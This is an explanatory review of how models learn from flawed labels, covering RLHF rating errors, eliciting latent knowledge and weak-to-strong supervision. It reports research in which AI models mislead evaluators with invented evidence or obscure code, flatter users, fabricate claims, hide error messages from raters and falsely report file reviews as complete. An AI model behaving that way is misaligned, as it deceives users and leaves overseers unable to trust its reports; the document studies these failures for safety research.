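*Skill generalization* means combining facts from several sources to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. For example, a model could work out where a company's founder was born if one expert knew who founded the company and another knew that person's birthplace. When asked this kind of question directly, the models were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. They were right more than 60% of the time when they could write out the intermediate step. Skill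 generalization was the least reliable of the three, but it does not depend on votes.

### What the cancellation requires

Even if errors are independent, a model needs enough data to overcome them. The factor 1 − 2*r* shrinks the right label's lead over the wrong one, and the number of labels needed to detect a lead grows roughly with the inverse square of its size. At a 30% error rate, a model needs about six times as many labels as it would without errors, and at 45%, about a hundred times as many. Rolnick and colleagues found a similar increase on MNIST, where reaching 90% accuracy took 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty, or about half a million labels in all.

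Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, studied what happens with less data by training a small language model on 2,818 examples of tasks such as choosing which department should handle a message. Another AI model had written the examples and their labels. They then replaced some labels with either a random wrong option or the wrong option that the model most easily confused with the right one.

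| Change to the training labels | Labels left unchanged | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.9% |
| Random errors, lower rate | 81% | 83.5% |
| Random errors, higher rate | 61% | 78.1% |
| Errors that all go to the most confusable option | 81% | 79.4% |

Before this training, the model was 69.4% accurate. In the third row, it improved by almost nine points, even though its labels were less accurate than it already was. In the last row, it ended up slightly less accurate than its labels. The right label was still about four times as common as the wrong one, so these errors should also cancel out with unlimited data, but most answers had only 30 to 130 examples. The figures for corrupted labels come from single training runs. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable options using the test questions, which may exaggerate the harm.

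The model must also avoid memorising individual labels. A large network can learn every label in its training set, including the wrong ones, in which case it doesn't average out their errors. The order in which networks learn usually prevents this. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reviews evidence that they pick up consistent patterns first and fit individual errors later, so stopping training early can leave the errors out.

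In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems using an answer key that was half wrong. They tracked the answer the model gave most often over several attempts at each problem. Early in training, these answers improved about as fast on mislabelled problems as on correctly labelled ones, but later the mislabelled problems fell behind. The researchers therefore replaced a label during training with the model's most frequent answer if that answer differed from the label, had stayed the same over time and was becoming more frequent. In one test with half of the labels wrong, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%, about what the model achieved with only 10% of labels wrong. The method would also reinforce any wrong answer that the model gives more and more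 consistently.

That model was learning by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which software checks each answer against a key or a set of tests and rewards the ones that pass. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a threshold for this kind of training. If the grader accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *α* of false ones, what matters is the difference

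*J* = *s* − *α*.

When labels flip at the same rate *r* in both directions, *J* equals 1 − 2*r*, the same factor as before. If *J* is positive and the model initially produces at least some correct answers, false answers gradually disappear, and noise only slows the process. If *J* is negative, false answers take over. Experiments on Python programming with artificially noisy grading reproduced this boundary at *J* = 0.

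A good average can hide problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction with test suites that were naturally too lenient, and found that false answers did not become more common. However, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and those programs were concentrated in certain tasks.

Human errors can be much more harmful than artificial ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning ordinary questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones. A method designed to compensate for independent errors gave no consistent improvement. Zhu and Kang attribute this to real errors depending on the question.

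Zhu and Kang also re-examined a claim that models learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong labels. These labels were an AI model's answers that a grader had rejected. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of them, mostly because they were correct answers that the answer key or grading software had missed. This left only wrong labels, so averaging could not recover the correct answers. Training on them gave results 8% to 10% worse than training on correct labels, and no better than rewarding the model only for presenting its answer in the right format.

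### When most labellers make the same mistake

All of these results depend on the right answer being the most common one for each kind of question. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states that as votes from one model accumulate, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 different models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

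Suppose that 70% of labellers make the same mistake on one kind of question. A single label is then wrong 70% of the time, a majority vote of 11 labels is wrong 92% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is wrong more than 99.99% of the time. Collecting more labels therefore makes the model more likely to learn the mistake. This is true even if most labels in the whole dataset are right, because a model that can recognise this kind of question will learn the answer labellers usually give to it.

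Suppose these special questions make up 5% of a dataset, and every labeller makes random errors on 10% of the rest. The labellers who share the mistake are 85.5% accurate overall, and the other 30%, who always get the special questions right, are 90.5% accurate. With enough data, a model that gives the most common label will be 95% accurate, which is better than any of the labellers. But it will get all the special questions wrong, even though 30% of the labellers could have corrected it. A benchmark labelled by the same people would hide this fault, because the model would match 89% of the labels and a perfect model would match only 87%.

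One solution is skill selection, in which better-informed labellers answer more of the special questions. If each of them answered these questions three times as often as each of the other labellers, they would supply 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, of the labels, and the model would learn the right answer. But this requires either that somebody knows who is better informed, or that labellers recognise the questions they cannot answer and leave them to others. Replacing people with a panel of AI models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more errors in common.

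A model can thus be more accurate than every person who labelled its training data, but averaging alone cannot correct an error that most of them share. Correcting such an error requires another source of information, such as knowledge the model acquired in earlier training.

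## What a model learns from systematic rating errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a mistake more common in a model than it was among the raters. Ordinary training on labels makes a model reproduce them, whereas RLHF pushes it towards whichever replies score highest. If most raters score a certain kind of false answer highly, the model will give it more and more often.

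### From a rater's choice to a reward

The reward model gives each reply a score *r*. Developers usually fit it to raters' choices between pairs of replies with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

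Suppose a user asks for the year of a little-known battle. One reply confidently states the wrong year. The other gives the right year but warns that the records are poor. If raters choose the wrong answer 70% of the time, the best-fitting gap between the scores is

*r*(false) − *r*(correct) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

This reward model predicts the raters' judgements perfectly, and nothing in its data shows that the other 30% were right. Real reward models do pick up such habits. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that they favour length, sycophancy and overconfidence.

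When developers then train the assistant, or *policy*, to earn high scores, they penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal solution, which multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. In the battle example, this solution multiplies the odds of the false answer by (7/3)^β.

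| Strength of training (β) | False answers, if 50% before training | False answers, if 10% before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 2 | 84% | 38% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

If only 30% of raters had preferred the false answer, the gap would have been −0.85, and the same training would have almost eliminated that answer.

When there are many possible replies, the effect of light training depends on the average of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that raters prefer a given false reply to a given correct one. Light training favours correct replies when this average is negative, which can happen even if raters choose false replies more often than correct ones. For example, if raters prefer the false reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose the false reply in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average is −0.09. Heavy training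 is riskier because it depends on the highest scores, so a few unusually persuasive false replies may reverse the result.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour errors, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement with the error more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others.

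Researchers suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own requests, since they may hold the mistaken belief themselves. The Chatbot Arena votes fit this idea, because voters there rated replies to their own requests. Developers could cancel the bias by subtracting a penalty (0.85 in the battle example) from the scores of replies that endorse a false belief, but they would need to know which beliefs are false, which the raters failed to notice.

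### Do evaluators approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. To judge correctness reliably, the researchers used answers from readers with no time limit for the first task and an average of 34 tests per program for the second.

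The evaluators were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes for each reading question, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged answers that a small model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
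|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. Reduced effort by evaluators doesn't explain the change, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

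After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program was also wrong, but it was easier to read and passed 58.3%.

These evaluators were weak judges even before RLHF. On the reading task they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which few people can do.

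More seriously, the reading model had little chance to learn the right answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that training had cut each story to about 480 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the training, the reading model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

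They then used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened story, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as its reward rose, so the original result also depended on the choice of model or prompt. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* is a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original team. The team says that cutting long texts is common in practice. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is a fair model of such people, but the reading experiment therefore shows what happens when rewards contain almost no information about the truth, and ordinary RLHF rewards usually contain more. The programming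 result is less affected. Training truncated about 30% of the problems, and the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. However, the reward in the programming experiment came from two easy tests chosen to imitate human checking, and no person rated the programs during training.

### Later evidence

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has had misleading effects in real products, but they doubt how far this applies to paid annotators, who have less reason to want a pleasing answer.

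In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a small Llama model as a simulated shopping assistant before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature, the share of replies claiming it had the feature rose from 11.8% before RLHF to 67.9% after. When the assistant had no information, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

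The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same products and used the probabilities it assigned to the options as a measure of its beliefs. These probabilities changed less than its claims to users did. RLHF therefore seems to have weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims, without destroying the information.

Models can learn to invent facts even when nobody rewards falsehood directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, one model's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) proposes training with an opponent as a remedy.

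Recent commercial models also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review collections of files, then compared the models' reports with logs of which files they had opened. A file counted as covered if the model had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, 67.9% of 1,140 reviews were incomplete. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% described the review as complete, 27.5% did not mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it. Models that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as models that had covered every file.

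That study shows what a rater who reads only the final report would miss, but it did not examine how the models were trained, so it cannot show that human ratings caused the false reports.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Even a careful rater with no taste for flattery can reward the wrong behaviour if some of it is hidden. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an AI agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. They make the generous assumption that the rater forms beliefs about what happened and judges each log by its expected value under those beliefs. If *o* and *o*′ are two logs and *G* is the true value of what the agent did, then

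P(rater prefers *o* to *o*′) = σ(*k*[E(*G* | *o*) − E(*G* | *o*′)]),

where *k* measures how consistently the rater chooses the log that seems better. With enough of these choices, RLHF finds the policy whose logs look best, which may not be the policy that does best.

A policy that looks best to the rater without being best can go wrong in two ways compared with a truly optimal policy. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes the rater overestimate its results more and looks better as a result. In *overjustification*, it makes the rater underestimate its results less but achieves worse results. Lang and colleagues proved that if the agent's behaviour fully determines what the rater sees, such a policy must do at least one of these relative to any truly optimal policy that doesn't look best.

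To illustrate deceptive inflation with invented numbers, suppose an agent's attempt to install software succeeds 60% of the time. Success is worth 5 points, a failure with a visible error message −5, a failure with a hidden message −6, and not trying 0. Normal logging is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point on average, while hiding errors is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.6. When the installation is missing from the log, suppose the rater believes there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. The rater then scores the missing entry at −1.5, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4 points, and RLHF selects it. Normal logging would look better only if the rater were more than 83% sure that a missing entry meant a hidden failure.

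Overjustification arises when the rater is too suspicious. Suppose a different installation always succeeds, is worth 5 points, and normally leaves no message. A detailed log would prove that it worked but would waste a point's worth of the rater's time. If the rater thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or no attempt, they will value the silent installation at 2.5 points and the logged one at 4. The agent therefore learns to write the detailed log, which reduces the installation's true value from 5 points to 4.

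Developers who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF failed, and the correction produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices could not reveal how much the rater minded the suppression. In practice, developers do not know raters' beliefs in nearly this much detail. A simpler remedy would be to let the rater ask the model what happened, but that works only if the model answers honestly.

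### Eliciting latent knowledge

In a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting honest answers in this situation *eliciting latent knowledge*. "Knowledge" here means information that a model uses internally, whether or not it appears in the model's answers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short summary on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Some plans would produce reassuring pictures only because they involve tampering with the cameras. The model must represent the tampering to predict the pictures correctly, but a person who sees only the pictures will not know about it.

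Suppose developers train this model to answer questions about what is really happening, using human answers as labels. It could learn to report what its own internal information implies, or it could learn to predict what a person looking at the pictures would believe. The report calls the second kind of model a *human simulator*.

Training on these labels does not favour an honest model over a human simulator, which predicts what the labeller would say. Suppose tampered cameras fool the labeller on 20 of 1,000 training questions. An honest model that knows all the answers matches 980 labels, while the simulator matches all 1,000. If the developers remove the 20 bad labels, both models match the remaining 980, so training still does not favour the honest one. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help.

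*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into two theorems about ideally capable models, meaning models that adopt the best policy for their goal however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every ideally capable model trained on that feedback will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator or one that does not. This second theorem assumes that the training method does not favour any one of several equally capable models.

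Purely random slips do not favour the simulator, since no model can predict them. Only systematic mistakes do.

Real training tends to find some solutions more easily than others, even when they score equally well, so the theorems do not show that real models are human simulators. If a model already represents the facts, learning to report them might be easier than learning to work out what a person would think. Learning to simulate people might also be easy, because the model has been trained on so much of their writing. Friedl and colleagues leave open which of these happens, and they also assume that the model and its developers describe the world in the same terms.

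### Reading the answer from inside the model

One response is to ignore the model's answers and look for the truth in its internal activity. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small program that reads a model's activity and outputs a probability. They gave a language model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probe's probabilities that these two versions are true, training minimises

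(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 50% to everything. Neither term requires human labels. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and it remained accurate when prompts led a model to answer incorrectly.

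But many things besides truth satisfy these conditions. A human simulator's answers are consistent too, since a person who believes "yes" will usually reject "no". *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that adding the opinion of a character called Alice to the prompts often led the probe to track her opinion instead of the right answer. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) found that this method and another kind of probe failed to generalise in very basic ways.

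Wen and colleagues also tried a probe on their RLHF-trained model, but it did little better than chance. Similar probes had detected bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. One possible reason for the difference is that the small RLHF-trained model did not internally represent whether its programs were wrong, which a probe needs in order to detect errors.

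### Why models often stay truthful

Current models often give users unwelcome answers, even though their raters make all these mistakes. The simplest explanation is that raters usually prefer the truth when they can recognise it. Crowdworkers in the study by Sharma and colleagues mostly chose corrections over flattering falsehoods. Stronger selection also made replies more truthful on the 60% to 70% of questions where the reward models of Shapira and colleagues did not favour the user's error.

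Being right is also often an efficient way to win approval. When Chandna and colleagues retrained a model with the full story, it improved by 23 percentage points, even though its reward model had learned from ordinary human preferences. Finding the correct answer gave the model a basis for its arguments.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that models do not plan ways to cover up their mistakes and will generally admit them when asked directly. This evidence is informal, and other informal reports conflict with it. In the comments on *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, a user describes asking a chatbot for quotations from a document. The chatbot made them up, then made up more when the user insisted on real ones.

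Most of this evidence comes from questions that somebody could check. A human simulator, which only predicts its judges well, would also be truthful on those questions, so they cannot be used to distinguish it from an honest model. Redwood Research's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that models oversell their work mostly on larger and more difficult tasks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested more directly whether a model's honesty depends on its grader. The researchers gave versions of a model related to OpenAI's o3 different beliefs about what the grader rewarded, then put them in situations where keeping a promise conflicted with finishing a task. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke its promise 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing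 the task. An early version's behaviour depended much less on what it believed about the grader. Some of the late version's honesty therefore came from expecting a reward for it.

The best test is a question on which the usual judge would be fooled but the researchers know the answer. The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues come close, because the researchers could see from the logs what each model did, while a user would normally see only its report. Claude Opus 5 left 61 reviews incomplete and disclosed this in 25 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol left 59 incomplete and disclosed this in 3.

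## Weak-to-strong supervision

A model trained on mistaken labels may learn to give true answers, or it may learn to predict what its labellers would say. Researchers can measure which it has learned if they know the true answers and the labeller does not. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a less capable model labels the data, a more capable model trains on those labels, and researchers grade the more capable model's answers against the true ones. The less capable model stands in for people who supervise an AI system that knows more than they do.

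### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the experiment at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power in its initial training as the smallest. The researchers trained a small model, the *teacher*, on true labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then trained a larger model, the *student*, on the teacher's labels. To estimate how well the student could have done, they also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels and called its accuracy the *ceiling*.

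They then calculated the

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, which is a score of 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, meaning it does as well as if it had trained on true labels. The measure is unreliable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. With a teacher at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes the score by 0.5.

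The results varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | An extra training term that rewards confidence, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student |
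| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | A chain of models, each labelling data for a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which replies ChatGPT's raters preferred | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the ratings, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The poor result on the last task matters because RLHF depends on a reward model that predicts raters' choices. But the "true" labels in that task were the raters' choices. A student that recovered the whole gap would match the raters as well as a model trained on their choices, and would probably share many of their systematic errors. The task therefore tests how well a student can make up for a small model's mistakes, but not whether it would make up for the raters' own.

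A positive score also does not mean that the training helped. In chess, some students with much weaker teachers ended up worse than the same model had been before training on any puzzles. Their scores were still positive because they beat their teachers, and the formula compares them only with their teachers.

### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label, including when the teacher is wrong. The extra term in the table, the *auxiliary confidence loss*, reduces this pressure. Let *f*_w be the teacher's probability that the answer is yes, and let *f̂* be the student's own answer, rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. Training then pulls the student's probability towards

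(1 − *α*)*f*_w + *αf̂*,

where *α* sets how much weight the student's own answer gets.

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which counts as a yes, or 1. Ordinary training would pull the student's probability down towards 0.3. With *α* = 0.75, the largest value Burns and colleagues used, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's answer stays yes. They raised *α* gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training so that the student could first learn the task from the teacher.

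They also set the rounding cut-off so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch counted as yes. This suited their datasets, which they had balanced so that about half of the true answers were yes, but a developer without true labels might not know the right proportion.

The extra term made students repeat fewer of their teachers' mistakes. In the most successful cases, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. The term was slightly harmful for small students. It strengthens the student's existing predictions, so it helps only if the student's confident predictions are usually right when they differ from the teacher's labels.

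EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, repeated the language experiments, mostly with a similar confidence term. Its student models recovered part of the performance gap on all but four datasets.

### Why a student can correct its teacher

A large language model is trained on a great deal of text before it is given the teacher's labels, so it may already be able to tell a correct answer to a science question from a wrong one. The labels then only have to identify the distinction the task requires, and flawed labels can often do that. Burns and colleagues put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of training the model. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well this way as after training on a full set of true labels.

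They also trained linear probes on true labels to read the right answers from the models' internal activity. The probes averaged 72% accuracy before the models had any task training and 78% after the models had trained on their teachers' labels, so training on these flawed labels made the right answers easier to read. Models fully trained on true labels reached 82%.

The student must also find the teacher's mistakes harder to learn than the truth. The large students seem to have, since they repeated fewer of those mistakes than small students did. But with a much weaker teacher, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to learn the mistakes. On the language datasets, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the fraction of the gap recovered by about 0.15, but nobody can identify that moment without true labels.

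To test this explanation, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors cancel out. When the teacher used only features that the student also had, so the student could copy it exactly, the student hardly improved on its labels.

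The most extreme test added the teacher's verdict to every question, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or the same with "incorrect". The student could then match every label by repeating the verdict. The fraction of the performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. Even a student that has all the knowledge it needs may fail to use it if copying the teacher is easier.

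### When neighbouring examples have correct labels

Mathematical work explains how a student can overcome its teacher's errors even when they are not random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a crude teacher that labels film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative in the reverse case, and gives no label if the counts are equal. It labels the same review the same way every time, so repeated labels would not correct its mistakes.

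Suppose a critic calls a film "an incredible waste of time". The rule wrongly labels this review positive, but it would correctly label "a horrible waste of time" negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer cannot match both labels. If the mislabelled reviews have many correctly labelled paraphrases, the student will match more of its training labels by ignoring the mistakes.

The theory expresses this with a number *c*. Take the reviews of one true class, and suppose the teacher mislabels a share *α* of them. Suppose also that, on a share *u* of the correctly labelled ones, the student is right and gives the same answer to every paraphrase. The neighbours of those reviews must include at least a share *cu* of the mislabelled ones. The student is right about those too, so its error rate is at most

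(1 − *α*)(1 − *u*) + *α*(1 − *cu*).

The student is wrong on at most 6.9% of the reviews if the teacher mislabels 10% of them, *u* is 95% and *c* is 0.8. Lang and colleagues prove related limits that use the student's disagreement with its teacher, which researchers can measure directly. They also extend these limits to students that are consistent only on average.

They also tested a simple classifier, which used a pretrained language model's representation of the text, by applying the method to real film reviews. The table gives the student's result from the worst of five training runs.

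| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the rule mislabelled | 11% | 33% |
| Estimated *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Predicted limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews the rule left unlabelled | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The estimated limits had pointed to this difference. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, for which it had received no labels.

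The condition fails when mistakes cluster. If labellers share a misconception about a whole kind of question, the neighbours of a mislabelled question have wrong labels too, so *c* is close to zero and a consistent student will learn the misconception.

### Gain and misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider tasks where the answer is a number and measure error as the average squared difference. They call the error between the trained student and its teacher the *misfit*, and prove that under certain conditions

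student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

For example, if the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student still differs from the teacher by 0.04 after training, the student's error is at most 0.06, because the 0.04 is teacher error that the student did not learn.

The proof treats each possible way of answering the questions as a point in space, with squared distance as the error between two points. The student can reach only the points in one region, and training moves it to the point in that region closest to the teacher. The proof assumes that the truth lies inside the region and that the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The lines from the trained student to the teacher and to the truth then form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from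 student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

The region is convex if, for example, developers train only the last layer of a network. If the region also contains the teacher's point, the student copies the teacher exactly, so the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with a different measure of misfit.

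Weak-to-strong generalization can occur even in simple models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose internal features are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only how the network combines them. They proved that a student with many such features can outperform a teacher with few, even though it learns only from the teacher's labels, if training stops early enough.

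Developers can measure misfit, the disagreement between student and teacher, without any true labels, which makes the theorem by Charikar and colleagues an attractive way to estimate how much a student has improved on its teacher. But the guarantee depends on the student being able to represent the true function, or something close to it, and developers cannot confirm that from the teacher's labels.

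### Choosing a teacher

The most accurate teacher is not always the best one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn in a linear way from fixed features. Part of a teacher's error is something the student can represent, and the student inherits it. The student filters out the rest. For the simplest kind of student,

student's error = error with true labels + inherited error.

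Suppose the student would make no errors if trained on true labels. One teacher has an error of 5, and the student inherits 1 of it. Another teacher has an error of 3, and the student inherits all of it. The less accurate teacher produces the better student, with an error of 1 instead of 3.

Methods such as Dawid and Skene's rely on agreement between labellers, which cannot show which errors a student will inherit. Li and Cai give an example with two teachers and two possible sets of true answers. Each teacher, and each student trained on its labels, makes the same predictions whichever set is true. But the error of a student trained on the first teacher's labels is 1 higher than the teacher's if one set is true, and 3 lower if the other is. A developer could not work out which case applied from unlabelled data, however much they had.

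A small number of true labels can settle the question. For a choice among *m* teachers, the missing information is at most *m* − 1 numbers, however many features the student has. These results cover linear learners, so they do not apply directly to a language model whose internal layers all change during training.

### Filtering the teacher's labels

Developers can also keep a weak teacher but discard its doubtful labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate the probability that a teacher's answer is right, based on the teacher's internal activity at the end of the answer. They train the network on questions with known answers, then use it to score the teacher's answers on other benchmarks. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

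The table shows average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a network.

| | OLMo2-1B teaching OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B teaching Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen teacher labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
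| Student trained on the most trusted labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

When Qwen3-0.6B was the teacher, about 98% of the labels that passed the filter were correct, even though the model was right only about half the time overall. In five of eight model pairs, training on trusted labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on true labels. It was better in one pair and worse in two.

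Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure recovery using the student's accuracy before training as the baseline, whereas Burns and colleagues used the teacher's accuracy. By the first measure, OLMo2-13B recovered 12% of the possible improvement with random labels and 96% with trusted ones. The Burns formula would give 83% and 99%, and would already give the student 81% before training. A high score on the Burns formula may therefore mostly reflect what the student could already do.

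The filter mattered less on mathematics. A teacher that solved 4.3% of problems from AIME, a difficult school competition, labelled problems for a larger model that solved 18.9%. After training, the larger model solved 26.0% with randomly selected labels, 26.6% with trusted labels and 27.4% with true labels.

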